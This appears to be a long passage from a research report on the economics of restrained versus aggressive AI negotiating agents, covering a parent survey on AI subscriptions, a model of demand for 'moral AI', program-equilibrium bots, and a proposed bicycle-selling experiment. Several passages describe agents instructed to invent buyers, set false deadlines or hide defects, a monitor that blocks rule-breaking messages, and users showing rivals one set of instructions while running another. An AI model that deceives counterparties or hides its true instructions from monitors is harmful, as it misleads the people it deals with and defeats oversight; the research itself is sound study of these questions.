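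In the main experiment, 458 parents, nearly half the sample, wanted AI use banned for all students but had a child who used it. Asked why they let the child use it, 20 percent said the child would otherwise fall behind, the most common answer. Others said they allowed AI only outside schoolwork or under supervision, and some said they couldn't control its use. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a press release from the research cluster to which one of the economists belongs, describes the 20 percent as a share of parents in general, but it is about 9 percent of the whole sample. The researchers consider 20 percent a lower bound, since short written answers often leave out a person's motives. One parent wrote, "We let him use AI so he can keep up with his peers", which either Ana or Ben might have written.

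Whether a parent is in a dilemma also depends on the price of the subscription. Take a mother whose values match the line in the table and who would rather no child had AI. At $10 for three months, she would buy regardless of what other parents did, which makes her a dilemma type. At $20, she would buy only once about a third of other teenagers used AI, which makes her an assurance type. At the real price of $60, she would never buy. Only about 3 percent of American households had an AI subscription in February 2026, according to KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026).

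### A class in which nobody uses AI

Bursztyn and colleagues asked about the all-restrained case once, at the end of another experiment. 200 parents rated how likely they would be to allow their own child AI tools if nobody else in the class had them, and a majority thought it unlikely. Ana would give the same answer, and it suggests a negative greed gap. But extrapolating the average price in the main experiment to zero peer use still gives about $14. In the version without the sentence about benefits, the same calculation gives about $12 for parents who read no warning and $11 for those who did.

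The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one describes a majority and the other an average. The researchers counted any price above $60 as $60, and parents could offer nothing. An average of $14 could therefore come from as few as 23 percent of parents offering the full $60 while the rest offered nothing. Most parents could be like Ana, with a minority of very keen parents like Ben accounting for the whole $14. The researchers have put their anonymised data online, so others can count how many parents offered little or nothing in the 20 percent scenario and more in the others.

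The line may also bend below 20 percent, where there is no data. For the average to reach zero, it would have to fall by $17 between 20 percent and zero, nearly five times as steeply as elsewhere. That seems unlikely, although Sen's two games differ only at the end of the scale, where everybody else cooperates. Being the only child in a class who uses AI may also feel different from being one of the 20 percent who do, particularly if a teacher notices.

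The question about the class differed from the priced scenarios in other ways too. If nobody in a class uses AI, the school may well have forbidden it, and a parent who wouldn't allow it may just be following the rules. All 200 parents had also read the warning, and no money depended on their answers, so they could sound responsible without giving anything up. These differences would all make the parents seem more restrained than they are.

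Before the question about the class, the researchers asked the same 200 parents to imagine that either 20 or 80 percent of teenagers used AI, and then asked whether they would want it banned for all students. They wanted to test whether parents take popularity as a sign of quality, in which case support for a ban should fall as use spreads. But the question also resembles the vote on the bicycle website, where Ben backs a ban in a rough market but not among restrained rivals. If many parents were like him, fewer should have supported a ban in the 20 percent scenario than in the 80 percent one.

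Support was only 2 points lower there. With so few parents, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 11 points higher to 16 points lower, so perhaps as many as one parent in six would have voted as Ben does. In a larger experiment, the researchers told 674 parents that either about 40 or about 80 percent of teenagers in their state used AI. Each figure was true of a sample they had surveyed there. Support for a ban again hardly differed, but the message changed parents' own estimates of use by only 15 points. Both results are slight evidence of assurance preferences. But parents may have been thinking about what is good for children in general, and forgotten that their own child could be one of the few with an advantage.

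*Protective-Design Pre-Emption in Child-Facing Generative AI* (2026), a paper on why children end up with general-purpose chatbots, cites the study as showing that parents who oppose AI in schools will still pay for it "once usage is established" among their child's peers. This implies that they wouldn't pay before then. But the average parent offered about $17 when only a fifth of teenagers used AI, and nobody has yet reported what the parents who wanted a ban offered in that scenario.

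### Scenarios that will not occur

The $14 figure also has problems. The researchers promised to pay out on whichever scenario came closest to actual use in the parent's state, measured as the share of parents there who said their child used AI at least rarely. That share was above 70 percent in every region in their data except South Dakota, so for nearly all parents only the price in the 80 percent box could count.

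Other surveys suggest that a parent might have guessed this. Techno Sapiens' *New data* reports that 86 percent of American children aged 9 to 17 have used or interacted with AI, under a broad definition that includes AI summaries in search results. A Pew study covered by Fortune (2026) found that most teenagers use AI for schoolwork.

Suppose a parent would pay nothing for the subscription if only 20 percent of teenagers used AI, but writes $14 in that box. If the researchers select her, this scenario is the one that counts, and the random sum is equally likely to be anything up to $60, the mistake costs her $1.63 on average. With a one in a hundred chance of selection, the expected cost is 1.6 cents. If she also thinks the scenario has a one in ten chance of being the closest, it is less than a fifth of a cent.

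The researchers can reply that parents' beliefs at the time are what matter, and that parents rated all four scenarios as reasonably likely. Parents also had nothing to gain by giving a false price. But such small stakes give people little reason to think hard about a world they have never seen. A parent could settle on a price for the world she knows and then subtract a few dollars for each lower scenario. Her prices would fall steadily but stay well above zero, whatever she would really do if other children gave up AI. Parents who saw only the 20 percent scenario had no other answer to adjust from, yet they still offered $18, which counts against this explanation. But they also knew roughly how many of their child's friends used AI, and may have priced that world instead. An experimenter could make the low scenario real by choosing which rivals each person faced.

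It is also unclear how well parents understood the pricing. Before naming a price, they had to say whether entering a higher price made them more likely, less likely or no more likely to get the subscription. Only 49.9 percent answered correctly, and the researchers excluded everyone else. In the social media study, 87 percent of students understood a similar point. If all the parents who didn't understand had guessed at random among the three answers, a third of them would have been right. Only a quarter of the original group would then have understood, and half of those kept in the study would have guessed correctly by luck. That share may be much smaller, because a wrong answer can look more attractive than the right one and draw more of the confused parents.

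Confusion matters more for the greed gap than for the finding about peers. A parent who misunderstood the offer and wrote something near the shop price in every box would raise the average in every scenario, including at zero peer use, without making the line steeper. So would a parent who guessed how the researchers would deliver the prize. The company sold no gift subscriptions, so the winners received $60 in cash and a sign-up link, and anyone who foresaw that should have written $60 in all four boxes. Most parents evidently didn't, since the average was less than half of that, but a few such answers would add a dollar or two to the $14.

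### An upgrade with other uses

Even a parent who would pay $14 when no other child had AI may not want to get ahead of anyone. A subscription is useful for hobbies, practising a language and, as one parent in the study mentioned, a job-hunting teenager's CV. *Protective-Design Pre-Emption in Child-Facing Generative AI* cites a study of high school students in which usefulness and enjoyment were linked to habitual AI use, as was social influence. The study of parents also couldn't ensure that the child used the subscription, so some parents may have been pricing it for themselves. A bluffing agent has few such uses, because a phantom bidder is useful only against a buyer. The part of the $14 that reflects these other uses therefore doesn't carry over to people like Ben.

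The $14 may also be too low because it reflects what parents would pay for an upgrade. In the main experiment, 94.5 percent of the parents said that their teenager already used AI, and the working paper notes that the vast majority of participants had only free versions. Without Claude Pro, those children would still have had the free chatbots. Some parents who offered nothing may have thought that free AI was enough to put a child ahead. To find out whether parents would choose restraint, researchers would have to offer them a choice between their child having AI and not having it.

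## What choosing a restrained agent would reveal

Companies could offer users of AI agents this kind of choice by selling two versions, one that can bluff and one that cannot. Ao and Wu's (2026) preprint, *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, presents a theoretical model of such a market, in which the sales figures would give a wrong count of people like Ana and people like Ben. Ao and Wu have no data on users, and they chose the payoffs for illustration.

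### Two agents on offer

In the model, randomly paired people play a single prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. One agent, which Ao and Wu call "moral AI", can only cooperate. The other leaves its user free to cooperate or defect, so it is unrestrained but not necessarily aggressive. Both cost nothing. Each person picks an agent, sees which one the other person picked, and then acts.

Some people are selfish and care only about material payoffs, which are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The others are conditional cooperators, who gain an extra b when both sides cooperate. With b = 3, mutual cooperation gives them 6, more than the 5 they would get by cheating a cooperator. Everyone knows how common each type is, but nobody can see anyone else's type. With these new payoffs, Ana represents the conditional cooperators and Ben the selfish people.

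With an unrestrained agent, Ana cooperates if she thinks the other side likely enough to do the same. Her threshold belief follows from the earlier formula, with R + b in place of R because Ao and Wu use R for the material payoff alone:

(P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S)

Ana's fear gap is 1 and she prefers 6 to 5 by 1, so her threshold is 1/2.

If 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators and nobody can get a restrained agent, everyone defects and earns 1, because a 40 percent chance of cooperation is too low for Ana to risk it. The conditional cooperators would gladly cooperate with each other, but they can't recognise one another.

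### Who takes the restrained agent

A restrained agent helps because other people can see it. A conditional cooperator who meets one knows that it can't defect, so she cooperates whatever she thinks of its owner. If Ana is the first to get a restrained agent, she earns 6 instead of 1 from each conditional cooperator she meets, and 0 instead of 1 from each selfish person. She gains on average if more than one in six people are conditional cooperators. In general, the threshold is (P − S)/(R + b − S).

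The advantage of choosing a restrained agent shrinks as more people choose one. Ana can earn 6 from somebody with a restrained agent by cooperating through an unrestrained one. Her own restraint makes a difference only with conditional cooperators who have unrestrained agents, and each new adopter leaves fewer of them. If 40 percent of the population are conditional cooperators, the gain and the loss balance once 70 percent of them have the restrained agent, which is 28 percent of the whole population.

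| Person and agent | Meets a restrained agent (28%) | Meets a conditional cooperator with an unrestrained agent (12%) | Meets a selfish person (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, restrained | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Ana, unrestrained | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Ben, restrained | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Ben, unrestrained | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.12 |

Ana does equally well with either agent, so some people like her choose the restrained one and others the unrestrained one. An unrestrained agent protects her from Ben and still lets her cooperate with anyone whose agent cannot cheat her. Of the 72 percent of people who choose the unrestrained agent, one in six (12 percentage points) are conditional cooperators. That fraction would be the same if conditional cooperators made up 30 or 45 percent of the population, because it is the fraction at which Ana does equally well with either agent. When she meets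 an unrestrained agent, restraint earns her 6 from one rival in six and nothing from the rest, for an average of 1, the same as she earns for certain by defecting.

Buying an unrestrained agent therefore doesn't prove that the buyer has dilemma preferences. How the buyer uses it would be better evidence. When Ana's or Ben's unrestrained agent meets a restrained one, the buyer knows for certain that the rival will cooperate. Ana then cooperates, while Ben defects. The Zürich and Royal Holloway experiments separated the types by this same response to cooperation.

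Choosing the restrained agent is better evidence, since Ao and Wu prove that selfish people never choose it in equilibrium. But a new market may take time to reach equilibrium, so some early adopters could be selfish. If nobody had a restrained agent yet, Ben could get one, earn 3 from each conditional cooperator and average 1.2, which beats the 1 he would otherwise earn. He does better with the unrestrained agent only after about 5 percent of the population have restrained agents that he can cheat. The model also leaves out people who would be restrained whatever others did, who would choose the restrained agent too.

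Total sales are even harder to interpret, because once conditional cooperators make up at least half the population, they can also cooperate without restrained agents. If they expect each other to do so, Ana earns the same with either agent, and the model doesn't determine which she chooses.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | What they do when two unrestrained agents meet | People who choose the restrained agent |
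|---|---|---|
| 10% | defect | none |
| 40% | defect | 28% |
| 70% | defect | 64% |
| 70% | cooperate | anywhere from none to 40% |

A company that sold no restrained agents could be serving a population in which 90 percent of people are selfish, or one in which 70 percent are cooperative and trusting.

The figures also depend on why Ana prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. Ao and Wu add 3 to the value of mutual cooperation. If we instead subtract 3 from the value of cheating a cooperator, much as Ana's scruple about honest sellers did, her threshold is still 1/2, but mutual cooperation is worth only 3 to her, so she has less to gain by committing herself. If 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators, only a quarter of those would then take the restrained agent, and one in three people with unrestrained agents would be like Ana. Ao and Wu say that experiments motivate their conditional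 cooperators but don't establish the particular form of preference they assume, so we shouldn't expect real sales to match the 70 percent.

### Demand that wears away

Ao and Wu then assume that the type with the higher material payoff becomes more common over time, which is a standard way to study how preferences evolve. The extra b doesn't count toward that payoff because it is a satisfaction, not a material gain.

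With 40 percent conditional cooperators, the selfish earn 2.12 on average. Conditional cooperators earn 1.2 with the restrained agent and 1.56 without it, or about 1.31 on average. Both types earn more than the 1 they would get if restrained agents didn't exist, but the selfish gain more, so they become more common. As they do, Ana has less reason to commit herself and fewer people choose restraint. This stops when conditional cooperators have fallen to one in six. At that point nobody takes the restrained agent, everybody defects, and the two types earn the same.

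Without restrained agents, the share would have stayed at 40 percent, since everybody would have defected and earned 1 from the start. So a product that made people cooperate leaves fewer people who want to cooperate. Ao and Wu call it "self-liquidating". They contrast this with an argument by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He argues that competition may favour AI systems without moral constraints because they can behave well when that is profitable and still take other profitable opportunities. In the model, restraint is valuable because it limits what an agent can do, and demand for it falls only because it also enriches the people who exploit it.

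This long-run result depends on earnings changing how common each type is, and Ao and Wu give no timescale for that. The assumption suits firms better than individuals. A firm that keeps losing to exploiters may close while its rivals expand. Losing twenty euros on a bicycle doesn't usually make someone selfish, though over years people may copy those who do well. Falling sales of a restrained agent might therefore mean that the population had changed as Ao and Wu describe, or that the same people with the same preferences had stopped trusting the label.

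### Unreliable labels and the right to refuse

Ao and Wu relax three assumptions of the model. In one version, each person sees the other's agent only some of the time, and in another the restraint sometimes fails. The table shows what happens when 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators.

| Version | Conditional cooperators who take the restrained agent | Share of conditional cooperators at which nobody takes it |
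|---|---|---|
| Agents always visible, restraint always holds | 70% | 16.7% |
| Agents visible half the time | 33% | 33.3% |
| Restraint fails one time in ten | 83% | 15.5% |

When people see each other's agents only half the time, Ana still has to cooperate in every match but gets cooperation in return less often. Demand falls by more than half, although nobody's preferences have changed. Selection against conditional cooperators also stops when they make up one third of the population instead of one sixth. With these payoffs, Ao and Wu's proof of this result applies when people see each other's agents more than a third of the time.

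Real agents are probably closer to this version than to the original. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, which requires each agent to publish a card describing its identity, provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't certify what the agent will refuse to do.

Occasional failure of the restraint has the opposite effect. If it fails one time in ten, conditional cooperators still trust the agent enough to cooperate, and its owner is sometimes free to defect when she meets an unrestrained agent. That protects her from Ben, but it also lets her cheat people like herself who cooperated because they saw the label. A slightly unreliable agent is therefore more popular than a perfect one, partly for a reason unrelated to liking restraint. Ao and Wu restrict this result to small failure rates, below one in three for these payoffs. They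 don't examine agents whose labels are seldom seen and whose restraint also fails.

The last extension lets people refuse to deal. After seeing each other's agents, both people decide whether to go ahead, and if either declines, both get a fixed payoff that is better than S and worse than R. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses a restrained agent and refuses to deal with anyone who has an aggressive one. Ben also chooses a restrained agent, because otherwise nobody would deal with him, and he earns 3 like everyone else. His choice shows that he wants to trade, and the selection against people like Ana stops because he can no longer exploit them.

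Refusal doesn't always lead to this outcome. Suppose the payoff for walking away is 0.5 and one person in ten is a conditional cooperator. In one equilibrium, all conditional cooperators choose the restrained agent and all selfish people choose the unrestrained one, so each person's choice reveals their type. In another, everyone chooses the restrained agent. The restrained agent could therefore attract a tenth of people or all of them, depending only on what people expect of each other.

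### An agent restrained only towards restrained agents

Ao and Wu's users can choose between an agent that always cooperates and one that leaves the decision to them. A company could also sell an agent that is restrained towards other restrained agents, including copies of itself, and aggressive towards the rest. It would protect Ana from Ben while letting her keep the cooperation of people like herself.

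Game theorists have studied such agents for decades, usually assuming that each can read the other's code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined two programmers who must each choose whether to open private disk space to public use. Each most wants to keep his own space closed while the other opens his, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each submits a program to decide for him, and the programs can read each other. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise.

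If both programmers hand it in, both programs cooperate, and with Ao and Wu's payoffs each programmer earns 3. If one of them hands in anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects, so he earns at most 1. Neither can gain by changing only his own program, so the pair of programs is what Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*. This holds even if both programmers are as selfish as Ben. Tennenholtz also shows that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold him to. Mutual defection is one of those outcomes, so letting programs read each other's code allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

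Checking whether two programs' texts match is a fragile test, since two programs that do the same thing will defect on each other if one has an extra space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even when different people wrote them in different languages. This is surprising, because each one's decision depends on the other's, but it follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

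It is hard to prove anything about the other agent if it is a large neural network. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) therefore studies programs that run the other program to see what it does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever. A design that Oesterheld published in 2019 avoids this by cooperating with a small probability and otherwise copying what the other program does in the simulation. If the probability is one in ten, the chain of simulations is about ten programs long on average.

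With three players, each program has to simulate two others, which each simulate two more, so the simulations keep branching and may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by coordinating the random numbers the simulated programs receive. They also prove that simulation can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless all the programs share a source of randomness. These difficulties would arise on a website with hundreds of sellers but not between two haggling agents.

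Suppose a company adds a conditional agent to Ao and Wu's market, and that agents can read each other. Against another conditional agent, Ben earns 3 with a conditional agent and 1 with an unrestrained one. Against an agent that always cooperates, he earns 3 with the conditional agent and 5 with the unrestrained one. With these payoffs, he should switch to the conditional agent as soon as more of his rivals have conditional agents than have agents that always cooperate.

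Ana has a reason to leave the always-cooperating agent too, because it earns her 0 against a selfish rival's unrestrained agent, while a conditional agent would earn her 1. If everybody has a conditional agent, she earns 6, Ben earns 3, and neither can do better by changing. Full take-up of conditional agents therefore doesn't separate the two types. Low take-up wouldn't either, because a conditional agent does no better than an unrestrained one for Ana or Ben until somebody else has a conditional agent.

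We could learn more from which conditional agent people choose. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but cheats programs that would cooperate with anybody. Ben would agree, since he gets 5 instead of 3 by cheating. Ana values cooperating at 6 and cheating at 5, so she would prefer FairBot. The two programs differ only in how they treat a rival that always cooperates, so the greed gap determines which one a user prefers. We would still learn little from the choice in a market where nobody's agent cooperated unconditionally, because FairBot and PrudentBot would earn their owners the same there.

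### Choosing unseen

All these agents gain something when rivals can see them. A user may choose one because she prefers restraint, or because rivals will see it and behave better. If rivals can't see the choice, the second reason disappears.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If programs get no information about each other, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game. The same holds if a player can always swap in a program that looks identical to the other side but behaves differently. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be instructions that people write for language models. If Ben can show his rivals one set of instructions and run his agent on another, his rivals' agents can't respond to the real ones.

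Economists have asked a similar question about human agents. Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that a contract rivals can't see doesn't work as a commitment if everyone knows that an ideal contract between principal and agent is available and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions usually don't hold, so terms written for other reasons, such as sharing risk, may commit the agent anyway. *Unobserved Delegation* describes cases in which hidden delegation is worthwhile, depending on whether the players may meet again and how likely they are to be observed. Something similar could happen with AI agents if most sellers kept their agent's restrained default setting, because rivals who knew this could expect restraint without seeing any particular agent's setting.

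In Ao and Wu's market with 40 percent conditional cooperators, nobody would want the restrained agent if the agents were hidden. If Ana chose it, she would commit to cooperating with strangers who are more likely than not to defect, and they couldn't respond to her commitment because they couldn't see it. A hidden choice is therefore about as informative as a plain instruction. Choosing the restrained agent is evidence against dilemma and deadlock preferences, but choosing the unrestrained one remains ambiguous.

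Hidden choices are more informative when everyone else is restrained and the user believes it. Ana then gets 6 from restraint and 5 from defecting, while Ben gets 3 from restraint and 5 from defecting. If Ben chooses restraint, it can't be to win cooperation, since he already has it. No study has offered users this choice. Zhu and colleagues hid from players whether their opponents were using AI help, but nothing restrained those opponents.

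Some people might also pick the unrestrained agent to stay in control. Han and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups had to reach a shared target to avoid a loss. Groups succeeded more often when their members let an agent play for them, but most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. A person with that attitude might keep the freedom to bluff and never use it. To avoid counting her with Ben, a researcher would have to offer restrained and aggressive agents that leave her the same amount of control, or look at what her agent does.

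People also have to believe that their choice is hidden. Suppose Ben's rivals have agents that are restrained unless they detect aggression. If he thinks they will detect his with probability d, an aggressive agent earns him 5 − 4d on average and a restrained one earns him 3. He would choose aggression if d is below one half and restraint if it is above. Ana would choose restraint at any value of d, so when d is above one half, their choices look the same.

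## An experiment for users of AI agents

This experiment is the report's own proposal, and nobody has run it. Participants would sell real belongings through AI agents, and the researchers would write the instructions for every agent in the market. The researchers could then place a seller among rivals whose agents really do hold back, and measure how much she would pay, or want to be paid, to have an aggressive one.

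The participants need to use agents because delegating changes people's behavior, and not always in the same direction. Han and colleagues review experiments in which handing a game to a programmed agent committed people to a strategy, because they could no longer change course in anger at what others did. They also cite work in which delegation made people more selfish or more inclined to cheat. Researchers therefore can't adjust the share of conditional cooperators among the Zürich students to account for AI agents.

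### The market

Each participant has something secondhand to sell, such as a bicycle. The researchers put sellers of similar goods into groups of five, so that each has four rivals, and recruit buyers who also use agents. An AI model interviews each seller about the item and the lowest price they would accept.

The researchers, not the sellers, write the agents' bargaining instructions, so the experiment doesn't rely on how well people put their wishes into words. They prepare two versions that differ in one paragraph. The restrained agent may not invent other buyers, set false deadlines or keep quiet about defects, while the aggressive agent may do all three when it helps. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) studies how well people can express their preferences to an AI agent. In that study, 296 people chose between lotteries, wrote a prompt describing their preferences, and then decided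 whether an agent should work from the prompt or from their past choices.

Instructions change how agents behave. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of language models playing a game of conquest, found that agents prompted to negotiate aggressively deceived significantly more often. But a restrained agent may sometimes break its rules, so a second program checks each of its messages and blocks any that break them. After the sale, everyone can read all the messages with the names removed.

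Every seller reads the same description of her rivals, "an AI agent acting for another seller". If the description changed along with the rivals' settings, the researchers couldn't tell which had affected the price. Such descriptions can matter, since people in the Osaka bargaining experiment made higher offers to a human than to an AI, though *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to human ones.

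The buyers could lose real money to the bluffs, so they should know in advance that some agents may mislead them, and a flat fee should cover the average loss. Refunding each misled buyer would be kinder, but the research budget would then bear the loss, and a seller might feel as free to lie as the people who misreported die rolls did.

### Seven answers and a draw

Each seller goes through five steps.

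1. She picks a restrained or an aggressive agent for an ordinary market, where every seller picks for herself.
2. She guesses how many of her four rivals picked a restrained agent, and earns a small bonus if she is right.
3. She names a price for switching her own agent from restrained to aggressive in each of five cases, in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of her rivals' agents are restrained.
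4. She names a price for restraining all five agents, her own included, in a market where all of them would otherwise be aggressive.
5. The researchers pick one seller from the group at random and draw the ordinary market or one of the six priced cases. They set the agents to match and apply that seller's answer. The agents then trade, and the goods change hands.

Participants pick before they guess because guessing what others would do made students at Royal Holloway more willing to cooperate. The researchers also shouldn't mention that they will compare the pick with the prices, since people might try to look consistent. The lottery experiment took a similar precaution by not telling people that their choices would be used to test the AI's accuracy.

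Sellers state their prices through the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. Students could not name a negative price for following others off TikTok, but sellers here can name any price from −€30 to €30. A computer then draws a number from the same range. If it is below the seller's price, her agent becomes aggressive and she pays that number, or receives the money if the number is negative. Otherwise her agent stays restrained and no money moves. A seller who would accept an aggressive agent only if she received at least €6 should therefore write −6. Each seller gets €40 for taking part, so nobody has to pay out of her own pocket.

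The price when every rival is restrained is the greed gap, T minus R. The price when no rival is restrained is the fear gap, P minus S, and the price for restraining everyone is R minus P. The students priced the same three differences for social media, but here the researchers can produce every case, including those that almost no parent could have faced.

### Sorting the sellers

| Price when all rivals are restrained | Price when no rival is restrained | Price for restraining everyone | Preferences |
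|---|---|---|---|
| below zero | above zero | above zero | assurance |
| above zero | above zero | above zero | dilemma |
| above zero | above zero | below zero | deadlock |
| below zero | above zero | below zero | likes to match rivals, and prefers matching in aggression |
| below zero | below zero | either | restraint whatever rivals do |
| above zero | below zero | either | chicken |

The first and last price columns are enough to separate the three main types if the fear gap is positive. The middle column identifies people who don't fit any of them.

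Suppose that Ana and Ben take part, along with Carl, whose bicycles sell only under pressure. Their prices, in euros, are invented.

| Seller | 0% of rivals restrained | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Restraining everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 7.50 | 3 | −1.50 | −6 | 12 |
| Ben | 12 | 10.50 | 9 | 7.50 | 6 | 12 |
| Carl | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | −8 |

All three expect one rival in four to be restrained, and all pick the aggressive agent in the first step. At that share, Ana would pay €7.50 for the aggressive agent. The price she would pay falls below zero between the 50 and 75 percent columns, and linear interpolation puts the change at two-thirds. If all four rivals were restrained, she would accept an aggressive agent only if she were paid at least €6, so she has assurance preferences.

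Ben would still pay €6 in the all-restrained case. He would also pay up to €12 to have everybody restrained, which makes him a dilemma type. Carl would also pay €6 in the all-restrained case, but he would want €8 to agree to restrain everyone, which makes him a deadlock type.

A prediction and a single choice couldn't have distinguished Ana, Ben and Carl, because all three would have expected their partner to defect and defected themselves. Around a quarter of participants did the same in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues.

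Real prices may not fall in a straight line. A seller with the preferences in Sen's assurance problem would name a positive price in every column except the last, so a design that stopped at 75 percent would wrongly group her with Ben.

Sellers also have to believe that the restrained agents won't bluff. If Ana thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the blocking program is a sham and all her rivals will bluff, her price becomes 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 12, or €1.20, and she looks like a dilemma type. Before naming prices, sellers should therefore read messages from an earlier market, including some that the program blocked. The researchers should then ask each seller how many of the four agents they still expect to bluff, and analyse the doubters separately.

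A harder problem is that the rivals didn't choose their restraint. If Ana likes to repay people who give something up, she has nothing to repay when the researchers set the agents, so the experiment may count too few people with assurance preferences. In a second version, the researchers could fill the all-restrained case with sellers who had picked restraint in the first step, and tell participants they had done so. They would have to collect those picks before anyone knew how the groups would form, or Ben might pick restraint to get into a group of honest rivals.

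### Aggression has to pay

In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no detectable effect on sales or prices. In a market like that, Ben's greed gap would be about zero, as would most people's, whatever they would want in a market where bluffing was profitable. The sign of Ben's price would depend on chance. Anyone with even a slight scruple would name a negative price, so the results would show many assurance types who gave up nothing by showing restraint.

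The researchers therefore need to measure the gain before they recruit anyone. They can do this cheaply by running the same agents with the same goods many times. In *Project Swap* (2026), the sequel to Project Deal, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the results more than the instructions did, so two versions of one agent may earn about the same.

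Suppose the sale price of a bicycle varies from run to run with a standard deviation of €20. With 800 runs of each version, the researchers would know the difference in average price between the versions to within about €2. They would need to repeat this for each number of restrained rivals. If the aggressive agent earned no more when all its rivals were restrained, they should choose other goods or another kind of deal before going on. A contest over a single price looks promising, because Vaccaro and colleagues linked dominant prompts to claiming more value but found no significant effect of dominance on other outcomes.

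The sellers should then see these figures, for instance that the aggressive agent earned €6 more on average alongside four restrained rivals and €12 more alongside four aggressive ones. That way they don't have to guess, as participants in Project Deal did. Ben then names prices equal to the extra earnings, which suggests that he cares only about money. Ana's last price is €12 below the extra earnings, so she would give up €12 to avoid bluffing against honest sellers.

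Sellers in this experiment need to know that bluffing is profitable, because otherwise their choices can't show whether they would give up the gain. Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell their players how well the AI performed, to avoid pushing them towards delegating, but they were studying whether people would use the AI at all.

### Errors in the prices

People tend to offer more money when they won't have to pay it. After Project Deal, 46 percent of participants said they would pay for a similar agent, but Anthropic didn't charge them for one.

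Real payment helps only if mistakes cost something. If Ana carelessly writes 6 instead of −6 in the all-restrained case, she loses €1.20 on average when that answer counts. If the researchers pick one seller in five for payment and draw each of the seven markets with equal probability, her expected loss is about 3 cents. Drawing the all-restrained case half the time raises it to 12 cents. Halving the range of prices would double that to 24 cents, but the range would then be too narrow for people with strong feelings. Because these sums are small, sellers also need practice rounds and a test of whether they understand the pricing. Half of the parents in the AI subscription study failed such a test.

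Some sellers will be reluctant to admit that they want an agent that lies, which would make Ben look like Ana. The easiest remedy is to hide each seller's choices from the others. In the chip-trading games run by Zhu and colleagues, players appeared only under names such as Bear and Bird. The researchers in the new experiment should also know sellers only by a code.

Wording is harder, because many more people cheated by turning a dial than by writing out a dishonest rule. The researchers could show half of the sellers the full list of tactics beside every price, and have the other half read it once and then choose between "setting A" and "setting B". They should publish both sets of answers, because real apps differ in the same way and neither set is the true one.

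**Guessing what the researchers want.** A participant who has just answered six questions about restraint can guess the topic, and may try to give the answers the researchers want. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth proposed measuring this effect by deliberately pushing participants in both directions and seeing how far their answers move. They tested the method in seven experiments with 11 standard laboratory games and around 19,000 participants. The size of the effect varied with the task, the group of participants and whether the money was real.

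The researchers could tell some sellers that they expect high prices for the aggressive agent, and tell others that they expect low ones. Suppose that in the all-restrained case, 45 percent of sellers name a negative price with neither message, 35 percent do so after the high-price message, and 52 percent after the low-price message. If the messages influenced sellers more than any hint in the ordinary instructions, the true share would lie between 35 and 52 percent. If the range ran from 10 to 90 percent, it would be too wide to be useful, and the experiment would have failed.

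Some sellers should see only the all-restrained case, as some parents saw only one scenario, so that the researchers can check whether seeing all five cases affects the answers.

The classification depends on whether each price is positive or negative, which is unreliable when the price is small. If Ana's answers scatter around −€6 with a standard deviation of €5, about one in nine will be above zero. If she answers twice, some time apart, and the researchers take the average, fewer than one in 20 averages will be above zero. Asking more questions wouldn't help with sellers who don't care either way. Half of them would land on each side of zero, so the researchers would mistake them for a mix of assurance and dilemma types.

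The researchers can measure this noise by asking sellers to price a change that does nothing, such as a different background colour for the agent's messages. Nearly everybody should price the colour at zero. Bursztyn and colleagues used maps in a related way, although people do value maps. If most prices for the colour fall between −€3 and €3, the researchers should treat prices in that range as zero and report those sellers as unclassified. Sellers who would pay €10 for the colour have probably misunderstood the pricing.

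### Experiments that come close

Several recent experiments contain parts of this design. Project Deal used real goods and payment, and Anthropic didn't reveal which of its four markets counted until volunteers had judged the results of all four. They therefore had reason to take each market seriously, as sellers would with a random draw.

In Project Swap, employees in six Anthropic offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for another. Each participant also ranked ten books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the people they represented. An agent selling a bicycle for money needs less information, mainly the item and the lowest acceptable price. In the re-runs, Anthropic varied the agents'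 instructions much as the proposed experiment would, but participants didn't choose the instructions or put a price on them.

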